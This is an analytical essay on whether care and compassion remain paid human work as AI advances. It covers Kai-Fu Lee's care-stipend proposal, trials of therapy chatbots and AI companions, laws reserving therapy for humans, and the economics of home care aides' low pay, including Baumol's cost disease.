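# Care and compassion as lasting human work under AI

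## Kai-Fu Lee's proposal to pay people for care

Care work is looking after people's bodies, minds or development, as nurses, aides, therapists, childcare workers and teachers do. Some technologists and economists expect it to keep employing humans even when artificial intelligence (AI) can do most of the reasoning, writing and calculating that employers now pay people for. They often extend this argument to relational work, in which the presence or attention of a particular person is part of what the customer values. The two categories only partly overlap. A concert pianist does relational work that is not care, and a nurse who watches monitors while patients sleep does care work that they might be happy to leave to a machine.

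The best-known version of the argument comes from Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who has worked on AI since the early 1980s, ran Google's business in China and then founded the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures. Lee set it out in the book *AI Superpowers* (2018), revised it in *AI 2041* (2021) and was still defending it in 2026.

Lee's thesis combines three questions: whether people will still want a human carer when a machine can do the job, what the work will pay, and how many jobs there will be. People could want human carers even if the work pays badly or employs few. Many people admire hand-painted portraits, for example, but very few painters make a living from them.

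### The forecast and the job chart

*AI Superpowers* starts from the prediction that AI will "technically" be able to replace 40 to 50 percent of US jobs within 15 years, a passage quoted in SF Magazine's review. Lee later put the date at 2033 in *Give the A.I. Economy a Human Touch*. He expected actual losses to be smaller, according to AI and Faith's review of *AI Superpowers*, but he also expected the unemployed to crowd into the remaining jobs and weaken workers' bargaining power. On December 2, 2026, he told a conference in Macau that 40 percent was "very conservative" because language models and agents had advanced faster than he predicted, as Ganglani reported in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%* (2026).

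Lee originally had a technical reason for expecting care work to escape automation. The AI of 2018 learned from huge amounts of data in a single domain and needed a measurable target, such as the default rate on a loan. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, Lee argued that putting a paranoid patient at ease was not an objective result that a program could train on. Developers have since found that people's ratings of a chatbot's replies work well enough as a target, so this argument is now weaker. Answering an audience question about counselling apps, Lee also argued that many people would refuse AI counselling even if AI did an acceptable job. He therefore thought human jobs would serve as a stop-gap for "a couple of decades", and perhaps permanently.

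Lee's thesis also grew out of personal experience. In September 2013 doctors diagnosed him with stage-four lymphoma, and a scan showed more than 20 tumours. Until then he had put work before everything. In *How AI can save our humanity*, a TED talk, Lee (2018) said that in 1991 he had been ready to leave his wife in labour to give a presentation to Apple's chief executive, and that he avoided the choice only because his daughter was born in time. In *How AI teaches us what it means to be human*, an interview on the Tools and Weapons podcast, he recalled that, with perhaps months to live, he did not want to spend even one more day working. He wanted to be with the family and friends who were nursing him through chemotherapy. Lee concluded that love is what people most need and that machines cannot give it. The story is moving, but it is incomplete as evidence about the labour market because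 Lee did not need to pay the carers he valued most.

The TED talk sorts jobs on a chart with two axes, one for how routine or creative a job is and one for how much compassion it needs. Filled in with examples from Lee's essays and books, it looks like this:

| | Little compassion needed | Much compassion needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Routine** | AI takes the job (telemarketers, insurance adjusters) | AI does the analysis and a human supplies the warmth (doctors, teachers, bartenders) |
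| **Creative or strategic** | AI becomes a tool for the human (scientists, artists) | Humans keep the job (chief executives, social workers) |

Lee expects most of the growth on the right-hand side of the chart, especially in the upper cell, because few displaced workers can become scientists or executives, while many can learn to look after someone. Jobs in that cell survive but lose much of their content. A doctor who no longer diagnoses still has a job, but the chart doesn't show what the remaining half of it is worth.

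It also has no axis for manual skill, which matters a good deal in care. In *The Human Promise of the AI Revolution*, an essay adapted from his book for the *Wall Street Journal*, Lee (2018) noted that robots lacked the dexterity to care for an elderly person or an infant. A home care nurse's job is therefore protected both by the patient's wish for a human and by the robot's lack of dexterity. Better robots would remove the second protection, regardless of how patients felt.

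### The social investment stipend

Lee did not expect the market to create enough of these jobs on its own. The central proposal of *AI Superpowers* is a social investment stipend, "a respectable government salary" for people who devote their time to care work, community service or education. Care work could mean raising or home-schooling young children, helping ageing parents, or assisting a friend with a disability. Community service would cover much of what volunteers do now, such as leading after-school programmes, guiding tours in parks or recording old people's memories. Education could mean professional training or classes that turn a hobby into a career. Lee wanted the options to be broad enough for every worker displaced by AI.

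Most of the care on this list has no customer, since nobody hires a daughter to look after her own mother. The stipend would pay for work that people already do for free, and that work would count as employment only because the government had decided to pay for it. This makes the three questions easier to answer for the stipend than for jobs in a clinic or a nursing agency. The stipend doesn't require anyone to prefer a human to a machine at a given price, a legislature would set the pay, and the number of places would depend on the budget.

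Lee developed the idea over about a year. In *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, a *New York Times* article from June 2017, he described "service jobs of love", such as taking an older person to the doctor or sponsoring a member of Alcoholics Anonymous. He proposed a "conditional universal basic income" for people in financial need who either trained for a new job or committed to a number of hours of such service. His 2018 essay kept the condition but mentioned no test of need, and it called the payment a salary.

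The proposal did not say how large the salary would be. The year before, Lee had tentatively suggested in an interview with VentureBeat a minimum of perhaps $2,000 a month, plus another $1,000 for people who did "many acts of love". Someone receiving the full $3,000 would have got two thirds of it without doing any caring, which is closer to a basic income with a bonus than to the later stipend. At $3,000 a month, every 10 million recipients would cost $360 billion a year.

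Lee proposed funding the payments by taxing wealthy companies. He warned that rates would have to be high, because the government would be supporting displaced workers while losing the income tax they used to pay. In a radio interview, WBUR's *What Does The Future Of Tech Hold?* (2018), he also proposed taxing the ultra-rich and suggested taxing the top portion of very large company profits. Lee thought this feasible in the United States and China, which would have enough successful AI companies to tax. Other countries might have to negotiate subsidies from whichever of the two supplied their software. In December 2026 he called for a tax on AI laboratories to pay for a displacement and retraining fund, but conceded that poor countries "probably will not have the AI tycoons to tax", as Wilkins reported in *Chinese Boss Says AI Will Replace Over 40 Percent of All Jobs* (2026).

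The obvious alternative to Lee's proposal is a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Lee accepted that some guaranteed income might prove necessary but called the basic income "an economic painkiller". *What Silicon Valley gets wrong about universal basic income* argues that an entrepreneur might use the money to start again, but most displaced workers could not tell which occupations would last and would retrain for another job that was about to vanish. Lee's weightier objection, which he made to IEEE Spectrum in *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, is that people see a job as their contribution to the world, and that many of those who lost theirs and got a cheque instead would become depressed, with suicide and substance abuse to follow.

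Paying people for care is hard to reconcile with the lesson Lee drew from his cancer. In his TED talk, he said the industrial age had "brainwashed" people into treating work as the reason they exist. If so, the remedy might be to stop believing it, and a basic income would give people time to do that. Lee told WBUR that people could rethink the work ethic over 30, 50 or 80 years, but that nobody can change what they already believe. On this reading, the stipend is a temporary measure for generations who still need a job to feel useful. That position is reasonable but weaker than the claim that care will be lasting human work.

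### The clinic

Lee's favourite example of a paid caring job is set in a clinic of the future, which he described to IEEE Spectrum. Sensors in the room measure the patient's body, a human asks about family history and symptoms, and AI diagnoses and proposes treatment. The doctor has the final choice at first, but over time very rarely overrules the system. The human's remaining work is to deliver the news warmly, listen to the patient's story and answer questions. In many countries a patient gets five minutes with a doctor, which is far too little for the patient even if it may be enough for the doctor.

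Longer visits require more staff. Lee reasoned that they would not need ten years of medical training, since they would no longer have to memorise symptoms and treatments. Four years would be enough to train a "compassionate caregiver", similar to today's nurse practitioner. The cost of health care would come "way down" and the number of caregivers would go "way up".

Both can happen together, but that depends largely on paying caregivers much less than doctors. If a caregiver spends twenty minutes with each patient instead of a doctor's five, the same patients need four times as many staff hours, and the wage bill falls only if the caregiver's hourly pay is less than a quarter of the doctor's. Savings elsewhere, such as from fewer wrong treatments, would allow somewhat higher pay. Still, the clinic creates more jobs partly by paying less for each one than for the job it replaces. That is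 a large pay cut for medicine as an occupation, though the new job could well be a promotion for a former telemarketer, and the stipend's education strand might even pay for the four years of study.

It is much less clear how many jobs the model could create. In *A Blueprint for Coexistence with Artificial Intelligence*, Lee predicted that such "doctors of love" would greatly outnumber today's doctors, and that new service jobs of all kinds could replace many, if not all, of the jobs lost to AI, which he put at half of all jobs. In the TED talk, he suggested that society might need ten times more teachers. He expected demand to grow because AI would make people richer, and richer people would spend more on services from other people. But these are hopes about scale, since Lee did not tally the jobs gained against the jobs lost. He had seen the difficulty himself in 2017, when he asked, "How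 many bartenders does a society really need?"

### What changed in *AI 2041*

*AI 2041* pairs stories by the science fiction writer Chen Qiufan with commentaries by Lee. In the commentary on work, Lee and Chen (2021) named creativity, empathy and dexterity as three abilities that AI would probably still struggle to master twenty years later. AI systems' mathematical discoveries in 2026 have already made the claim about creativity out of date, so the case for lasting human work now depends more on care.

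According to the passage on empathy, AI could not make another person feel understood, but even if the technology improved, it would be extremely hard to get people comfortable with robots in situations that call for care. Lee had offered this second point as a fallback at the Council on Foreign Relations, and it was now part of his main argument. In an interview that year, ITU's *2041 envisioned*, he granted that some people might come to prefer their favourite bots to spouses or friends. But he added that "AI will not love you back", which is a reason not to want a machine's company rather than a prediction that people will do without it.

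The book proposed "relearn, recalibrate, renaissance". Workers in endangered jobs would learn new skills in good time, with government subsidies for vocational courses. Employers would redesign existing jobs so that AI did the routine part and people did the part that needs warmth. A richer society with more free time would produce more art and invention. *AI Superpowers* had discussed a different set of three proposals, popular in Silicon Valley, that included retraining. Lee's view then, as SF Magazine summarised it, was that retraining mattered but could not cope with the change in the long run, though three years later he listed it first.

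The stipend no longer appears in the essay that Lee adapted from this commentary. Lee and Chen still called for a new social contract and an "astronomical" sum to fund the transition, but they meant the money to prepare people for jobs, including care jobs, and someone else would have to pay the wages.

By August 2026, Lee's case for human care work rested almost wholly on what people will accept. Launching a new book at Peking University, he conceded every data-rich field to AI and gave the public four pieces of career advice, the most important being to move towards human relationships. Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026) quotes him as saying that anyone handing over their future, their safety or their children "will only ever entrust them to a person". He gave nurses, teachers and tour guides as examples. This is easy to believe for a toddler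 left for the day, but a good deal of care requires less trust, such as a reminder to take a pill, help with homework, or someone to talk to at two in the morning. Families could use a machine for those hours and keep a person in charge, which would leave human carers with jobs but fewer hours of paid work.

### The objection about pay

The most persistent complaint against Lee appeared within a year of his TED talk. In *Love And Compassion Will Save Us When AI Takes Our Jobs*, a news report reposted by Lee's firm, Sinovation Ventures, the reporter called Lee's proposal "a nice idea" but pointed out that the jobs he had named were "notoriously underpaid" and, in the United States, often came without health insurance. The reporter's remedy was a universal basic income, which Lee wanted to avoid.

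Lee's comments on pay have changed. In 2017 he told VentureBeat that society should raise the status of service jobs, but on pay he said, "I don't think beggars can be choosers." By 2020 he was writing of an acute need to reassess caring jobs, both in how people regard them and in how much they pay, and *AI 2041* repeated the point.

The call to revalue care work is hard to disagree with, but it leaves open who would do the revaluing. Lee himself listed home care nurses among the safe professions in the *Wall Street Journal* essay, but warned that some people in those professions would have to compete with "a vast pool of desperate fellow workers". Employers with many applicants for each post have little reason to raise wages, even if the public has come to admire the work.

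The stipend could have raised pay for care workers. If the government paid a decent salary to anyone who looked after a parent at home, a care agency would have to offer more than that to hire them. The stipend would therefore set a wage floor for the whole occupation, including for people who never claimed it. Without it, better pay depends on patients, families and public insurers choosing to spend more while a growing number of applicants offer to work for less.

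## Therapy chatbots and AI companions: do people still want a human?

Psychotherapy is a good test of Lee's two claims from 2021, that AI could not make a person feel understood and that people would resist machine carers even if it could. Therapy is mostly talk, which language models do well, and psychologists already had a questionnaire to measure the therapeutic alliance, the bond and shared purpose between patient and therapist that Lee thought machines could not supply.

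### Feeling understood by a machine

In March 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College published the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. Therabot exchanges text messages with people who have depression, generalised anxiety or an eating disorder. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), 106 people got four weeks of unlimited access and 104 got none. Four weeks later, average symptoms had fallen by 51 percent among the depressed users and 31 percent among the anxious ones. Users at risk of eating disorders reported 19 percent less concern about their weight and body image.

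Users also rated their alliance with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist. They used it for an average of six hours, often started conversations themselves, and turned to it more at bad moments, including late at night. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend".

That is hard to reconcile with Lee's first claim. It tells us less about therapists' prospects. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that the control group was a waiting list, so the trial shows only that Therabot is better than no treatment. Jacobson considers the improvements comparable to those from good outpatient therapy, but that comparison relies on other studies with other patients. Researchers also supervised Therabot, checking its conversations and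 standing ready to intervene if someone became suicidal.

Limbic, a London company that sells mental health software, compared its AI with human therapists. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) gave 227 people a live session with an ordinary language model, the same model combined with Limbic's clinical software, or a licensed therapist. All three offered cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. Twenty-two clinicians then scored the anonymised transcripts blind, and rated 74.3 percent of the Limbic sessions higher than the top tenth of the human ones. Participants' own ratings of Limbic's AI and the human therapists were statistically indistinguishable.

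The human comparison group had only six therapists and 26 sessions, according to *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support LLM Performance in Psychotherapy* (2026), a blog summary of the study, so the "top tenth" amounts to two or three conversations. The summary also reports neuroscientist Michael Halassa's objection that participants knew they were there to evaluate agents and had not come for care. Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) notes that the sessions were text only, so the therapists could not use their voices or facial expressions.

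Good technique doesn't guarantee recovery, either. *When AI Meets CBT*, in the professional newsletter Therapist Brief, objected that Limbic had not compared patients' outcomes with those of standard therapy or shown how many people drop out. The company was also testing its own product. But the raters did not know which transcripts came from Limbic, and a much larger group of therapists would be unlikely to reverse the result completely. A machine can probably match a competent professional in a single typed session of CBT.

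### A human rival that did little for anxiety

The largest of the three trials lasted longer and measured symptoms. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (JAMA Network Open, April 2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to twelve weeks of Kai (a chatbot used through WhatsApp or iMessage), twelve weeks of face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list.

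Anxiety fell clearly more among Kai's users than among the students in group therapy, a difference of 2.17 points on a 21-point scale. Among students who began with clinical levels of anxiety, 57.9 percent of the Kai group dropped below the threshold, against 14.4 percent in group therapy and 9.8 percent on the waiting list, according to HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*. Depression improved more with Kai than on the waiting list, but the difference between Kai and group therapy was no longer significant after statistical adjustment. The groups did not differ on symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

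Kai's lead over group therapy on anxiety is weak evidence that it outperforms human therapists, because the group therapy did no measurable good for anxiety. Kai's lead over students on the waiting list, who got no treatment, was 2.15 points, almost exactly its lead over students who got therapy.

A second paper on the trial, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), covers 977 students. It reports that average anxiety scores fell from 7.22 to 6.31 among Kai users, but rose from 7.47 to 8.65 in group therapy and from 7.50 to 8.66 on the waiting list. More than half of Kai's lead therefore came from the other students getting worse. In *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026), lead author Anat Shoshani says the trial took place during prolonged national stress, so Kai may have protected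 students against that stress more than it cured them.

The therapy also gave each student little individual attention. One psychologist led a group of about 20 students for 90 minutes a week, or four and a half minutes of professional time per student. Kai users spent an estimated 82 minutes a week with a program that answered only them, remembered earlier conversations and was available at any hour. The trial can't separate the effect of using a machine from the effect of undivided attention. The comparison may still be fair for a health service, because it struggles to afford undivided human attention.

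Comparing Kai with one-to-one sessions would be a better test of what therapists offer. The trial's registry entry, *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (ISRCTN, 2025), describes a second experiment that compares Kai with weekly individual counselling at the university. The two 2026 papers cover only the first experiment.

The Kai results also call for caution because Shoshani, a professor at Reichman University, is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company that makes the chatbot. The team took precautions, such as having an assistant with no ties to the company handle the randomisation, but students reported their own symptoms and knew which treatment they were getting. The results also don't show how well the chatbot works alone, because licensed clinicians reviewed worrying messages flagged by software and could contact the student.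 EurekAlert! describes the human support team as available around the clock. A service like this still employs clinicians, though each can cover far more people than a therapist with a weekly caseload.

### Whether users still want a therapist

Dolan reports that Kai users became less inclined to seek traditional therapy, as Shoshani's team had predicted in the registry. This may be the most important result for jobs, though the headlines mostly left it out. Hurroz's *Times Are Changing*, a second-hand account by a company that sells an AI writing tool, reports that about three in ten students in each group wanted to see a therapist at the start, and that twelve weeks later the share had fallen among Kai users, risen on the waiting list and stayed about the same in group therapy.

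Fewer students were looking for help from a human. Some of that drop is to be expected if Kai worked, since people who feel better need less help. But some students may have settled for Kai while still needing something it could not give, such as treatment for trauma.

Even a single conversation can have this effect. In *A brief therapeutic conversation with AI*, 1,175 people across two experiments described a personal problem and then talked to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, which researchers had instructed to act as either a psychotherapist or a neutral interviewer. People who got the psychotherapist felt better about their problem, became more willing to use AI for therapy and became less willing to see a human clinician. The paper's full title refers to intentions to "exclusively" seek human therapy, so some of these people may want both. The researchers also didn't track whether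 people booked or cancelled appointments. Still, both studies are evidence against Lee's expectation that reluctance to use AI would protect human carers for decades, because that reluctance seems to weaken once people have tried it.

### Companions and loneliness

AI companions are chatbots, such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI, that people treat as friends, partners or confidants. The non-profit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in spring 2025 for its report *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* and found that 72 percent had tried an AI companion and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month. Many of them were playing or experimenting, so the share who have an AI friend is smaller than these figures.

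Short experiments suggest that AI companions relieve loneliness, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that chatting with an AI companion helped about as much as chatting with another person, and more than watching videos. Loneliness also fell over a week of daily use. Feeling heard explained much of the benefit.

The evidence on longer use looks less encouraging. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT, by text or voice, and followed them for four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, and the study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show that heavy use caused these outcomes.

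The Kai trial gives reason to suspect that much of the link between loneliness and chatbot use comes from lonely people seeking out chatbots. Shoshani and colleagues measured students' loneliness before anyone had used Kai. The loneliest students went on to write about 2,490 words a week to it, compared with 1,217 for the least lonely, and their anxiety improved more. The researchers did not report whether the students were any less lonely afterwards, and they warned that strong attachment to a chatbot could reduce a person's motivation to find human company.

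AI companions take few paid jobs directly, because most of their users would otherwise have had unpaid company or none. They matter more for the jobs Lee hoped society would create. Visiting a lonely old man and listening to his stories is close to the centre of his proposal, and an AI companion can now do the listening every evening at almost no cost. Governments could still pay people to visit, but they would have to argue that a human visit is worth the extra money.

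### The same words from a human

Researchers can isolate the value of a human author by giving people the same reply and changing only who they believe wrote it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak did something close to this in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024). Messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, but recipients felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI.

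*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants, who rated replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. The gap was largest for replies that expressed shared feeling and care, and people who wanted emotional engagement consistently chose a human over AI. Participants also found replies less supportive when they merely suspected that a human had used AI to help write them.

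In a small Chinese trial, *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (2026), researchers gave 60 young adults four weeks of text therapy and told all of them that their therapist was an AI. Half were actually talking to trained undergraduates. This half reported significantly more benefit and found the guidance more flexible and emotionally supportive, even though they had been told it came from an AI.

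I don't put much weight on this as a measure of what AI can do today. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model, and the researchers allowed access only at scheduled times, which removed one of a chatbot's main attractions. Neither form of therapy significantly reduced anxiety compared with a control group of 30 people who got no treatment.

These experiments support a narrower version of Lee's view. Machines can write words that make people feel understood, but many people value those words more when a person has chosen to spend time on them. This advantage for human carers should last as the technology improves, but it may be small. Therabot and Kai users knew they were talking to software and still reported a strong bond, so an immediate answer can matter more to people than having a human write it. None of the experiments asked participants to pay a therapist's fee for the human version.

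### What people tell surveys and what they buy

Human carers fare much better in surveys. In *Performance or Principle* (2025), Friis and Riley asked Americans about automating 940 occupations. Respondents supported automating 30 percent of them with AI as capable as it was then, and 58 percent if AI outperformed humans at lower cost. Much of the resistance was therefore about quality and price, and would fade as the technology improved.

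Care was the main exception. Respondents found it morally wrong to automate about 12 percent of occupations, including childcare workers, therapists and clergy, however good the AI became. Unlike Lee's argument, which rests on what machines can't do, this moral objection still applies as AI improves.

Public disapproval of AI therapists may not translate into paid work for human ones, for several reasons. Survey respondents judge what society should allow, and they can disapprove of AI therapists in general while using one themselves. They probably also picture a good therapist who is available right away, when the actual choice is often between a chatbot now and a human in three months. Opinions also change with experience, as the experiments on willingness to see a therapist showed. Finally, even if 70 percent of the public rejected AI therapy on principle, the other 30 percent could still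 move a large share of the business to chatbots.

The answer depends a lot on who is asked. In *Students' Perspectives on Digital Psychotherapy*, 16 of 20 interviewed students stressed that human interaction was essential to therapy, and few liked the idea of replacing a therapist with AI. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* surveyed people who already used chatbots for mental health support, and about four in five viewed these conversations positively. Yet fewer than half would recommend them to others, which suggests that people can find a chatbot helpful and still have doubts about it.

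The moral objection is probably firmest for childcare. A parent who hires a nanny is buying supervision and physical safety as well as affection, and the child can't judge whether the arrangement is working. An adult who wants to talk through a bad week can try a chatbot and stop if it doesn't help. So I expect Friis and Riley's results to predict behaviour much better for nurseries than for counselling.

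### New patients or lost clients

Chatbots could become very popular without taking work from therapists, if they mostly serve people who would otherwise get no treatment. Dartmouth quotes Jacobson's estimate that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Almost three quarters of the Therabot group were receiving no other treatment, and the Kai trial excluded students who were already in therapy, so these trials mainly show what chatbots do for people without a therapist.

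When a clinic has a long queue, its therapists stay busy even if some people leave the queue for a chatbot. The number of jobs then depends on how many therapists are trained and how many appointments are funded. Patients' preferences start to affect it only once the queue is short. Chatbots can also support human treatment. In Rollwage and colleagues' study of everyday use, some of the 8,920 people were patients of the English health service who used Limbic's app alongside sessions with a human therapist.

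But most patients don't pay the full cost of therapy themselves, and the insurer or health service that covers the rest may not share their preferences. Shoshani favours "stepped care", in which AI handles everyday distress and professionals concentrate on harder cases. This could be a sensible use of scarce therapists. It would also give the insurer or health service a reason to require everyone to try the chatbot first, and to fund fewer human appointments if most people never go on to see a professional. The remaining therapists would see more trauma and severe illness, where Kai's PTSD results suggest they are still needed, and fewer mild cases.

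### Laws that reserve therapy for humans

Legislators can require that humans provide therapy, whatever patients or insurers prefer. In August 2025, Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which reserves therapy for licensed professionals. AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic communication with clients, and a licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and, with the client's consent, for help with notes.

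Other states have been less strict. Also in 2025, Nevada barred companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care. Utah allowed mental health chatbots but required them to disclose that they are not human, and restricted what companies may do with users' data. More laws may follow. By March 2026, Intelligibberish had counted 78 bills on mental health chatbots in 27 states that year.

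The Illinois law protects therapists from competition with chatbots like Therabot or Kai when a company sells them as therapy. It does much less about a general-purpose chatbot that someone consults about a divorce, because the company can say it offers conversation or self-help. The law also provides no money for appointments, so a person who couldn't afford a therapist before the ban still can't, and may turn to a general chatbot with no clinicians watching for signs of crisis.

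Licensing could still preserve many jobs where an insurer or public service pays, since the payer would have to buy therapy from a licensed human or not provide it. But this protection is limited, because Illinois requires a professional to be involved but does not limit how many clients each one may take on. If AI writes the notes and drafts the treatment plans, a clinic can legally serve the same number of clients with fewer therapists.

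## Home care aides in the United States: why care can cost more and still pay little

Home care aides are less likely than therapists to lose work to chatbots, because they help older and disabled people wash, dress, eat and get out of bed, which software can't do without a capable robot. Yet aides earn just over half the average American wage, so a job can be hard to automate and still pay little.

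### What aides and nurses earn

Home health aides, personal care aides and nursing assistants make up the direct care workforce. Ruffini, Shen and Truskinovsky (2026), in *Who enters and who exits direct care jobs in long-term care settings?*, count 4.9 million of these workers. Their pay averaged $17.73 an hour in 2025, compared with $33.54 across all non-farm jobs. Many work part-time or on unstable schedules, so median earnings are $26,000 a year, according to Generations' *As a Matter of Facts*.

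Fewer than half of direct care workers in long-term care are still doing that work a year later. This figure counts an aide who moves to a hospital as having left, so it overstates how many give up care work. Dill, Iztayeva and colleagues, in *Occupational Transitions among Direct Care Workers in the United States*, counted only changes of occupation and found that 38 percent of workers changed occupation at some point during their survey period. In Ruffini and colleagues' data, many of the workers who left took no other paid job, and many of those were looking after someone without pay.

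Median pay for direct care workers, after inflation, rose 21 percent from $14.38 an hour in 2014 to $17.36 in 2024, according to *Direct Care Workers in the United States* (2025) by PHI, a research and advocacy group for care workers. Pay rose faster in home care (28 percent), residential care homes (26 percent) and nursing homes (23 percent). Overall pay probably rose less because more of the workforce moved into home care, which pays the least of the three at $16.77 an hour. According to *Rising Home Care and Falling Wages* (2026), this shift may worsen staff shortages unless home care pays better.

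Other caring jobs pay far more. Registered nurses averaged $101,420 in May 2025, or about $48.76 an hour for a full-time year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Elementary school teachers averaged $72,650, slightly above the $69,770 for all occupations, while preschool teachers averaged $43,030. Most nurses are women, and their work involves a lot of comforting, so neither feature necessarily makes a job low-paid. But nurses need a licence and years of study, which limits how many people can compete for the work.

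### Baumol's cost disease

In 1965 the economists William Baumol and William Bowen explained why orchestras and theatres kept running short of money even when they wasted none. Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) extended the explanation to teaching, hospitals and other services. People who buy an air conditioner don't care how many hours of labour went into it, but in teaching or live music the labour is what they are buying. A half-hour quintet requires a total of two and a half hours of labour from its five musicians, and audiences would not want it played faster.

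Suppose factory workers and carers both earn $20 an hour, and a factory worker makes one lamp an hour. New machines then let each worker make three an hour. Factories still need workers and compete for them, so the factory wage rises to $60, but the labour in a lamp still costs $20. Care agencies must now pay $60 too, or their staff will leave for the factories. Carers provide no more care per hour than before, so the labour cost of an hour of care triples to $60.

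In Baumol's equations, the cost of a unit of goods stays at W/b, where W is the starting wage and b is a worker's starting output. The cost of a unit of services is We^(rt)/a, where a is a service worker's output, r is the rate of productivity growth in the goods sector, and t is time. The cost of care therefore rises with productivity in an unrelated industry. *The Skill Content of AI* (Wong, 2026) cites figures showing that American prices for personal services and education have risen 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points a year faster than consumer goods prices since 1950.

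Cost disease explains why carers' wages rise along with other wages, but the gap between them can persist, leaving carers poorly paid. If aides earn $10 an hour and factory workers earn $20, tripling both wages takes them to $30 and $60. An hour of care then costs three times as much but still pays half the factory wage.

Customers may not keep buying at the higher price. Baumol expected that nonessential services would shrink into luxuries or be done by amateurs instead. In care, those amateurs are mostly relatives, and poorer families are the most likely to have to provide the care themselves.

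The argument also depends on carers having an outside option, meaning the best job they could take instead. *Book Review*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives the example of a violinist who can retrain for factory work, so orchestras must raise pay when factories do. Aides have such options today. Those who change occupations most often move to another health care job, such as medical assistant, and 95 percent of the moves PHI studied were into occupations with higher median pay and no extra schooling requirements.

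Baumol argued that the cost of services would rise unless their labour markets could somehow be "sealed off" and wages there held constant, which he thought most unlikely. AI could have a similar effect without barring carers from other work, by removing the jobs they might otherwise leave for.

### When the other jobs disappear

In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 80 make goods and 20 give care. Each earns one unit of goods. Automation then triples goods output from 80 units to 240 without needing any workers, and all 100 people move into care.

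Their pay now depends on how much the whole economy spends on care. Let s be care's share of total spending, G the output of goods, L the number of carers and w their wage. Spending on care is wL and total spending is wL + G, so wL = s(wL + G). Rearranging gives:

w = [s/(1−s)] × G/L

If people go on spending 20 percent of their money on care, the wage is 0.25 × 240/100, or 0.6. Goods output has tripled, but each worker can buy 40 percent fewer goods than before. Other assumptions give very different results:

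| Situation | Care's share of spending | Number of carers | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 20% | 20 | 1 |
| Output triples, but goods still need 80 workers | 20% | 20 | 3 |
| Goods need no workers | 20% | 100 | 0.6 |
| Goods need no workers | about 29% | 100 | 1 |
| Goods need no workers | 40% | 100 | 1.6 |
| Goods need no workers, and licences admit only 50 carers | 20% | 50 | 1.2 |

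After automation, a 20 percent share is always 60 units of goods. Baumol's carers earn 3 units each because only 20 people share the 60. If 100 people shared them, each would earn 0.6. Limiting licences to 50 carers would double the wage to 1.2 but leave the other 50 people with nothing. For a given amount of spending, more care jobs mean lower pay per job.

The wage of 0.6 also requires that displaced workers can no longer make goods. If each could still make and sell one unit using the old methods, nobody would accept less than 1 for caring. With care at 20 percent of spending, 32 people would go back to making goods, 68 would give care, and everyone would earn 1. How far care wages can fall therefore depends on whether people can still earn a living in some older way.

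### A floor under wages and a ceiling above them

The economist Pascual Restrepo thinks workers as a group would keep such a fallback. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which computers can do any useful work given enough computing power. A group of workers could always set up a "no-AGI zone" and produce what they produced before. In a competitive market they would do this only if it paid better, so total wages can't end up below their old level.

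The proof covers total wages, so carers could still lose while others gain. It also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Workers in a no-AGI zone would need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid them for both. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects the damage to be limited, because AI would also help expand the supply. In practice, a displaced bookkeeper couldn't revive the old economy unless customers, suppliers and employers joined them.

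In Restrepo's model, workers also can't earn more than it would cost to do their work with AI. People still do some jobs because their labor is cheap enough that the computing power is worth more elsewhere. If an AI tutor costs $5 an hour and parents think it is just as good, a human tutor can't charge more than $5. The limit rises to $15 if parents would pay $10 extra for a human.

Restrepo assumes that enough extra computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch. His example is an AI therapist that is always available, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired. The ceiling disappears for anyone who would refuse such a therapist at any price, but for everyone else it falls as AI gets cheaper relative to other goods.

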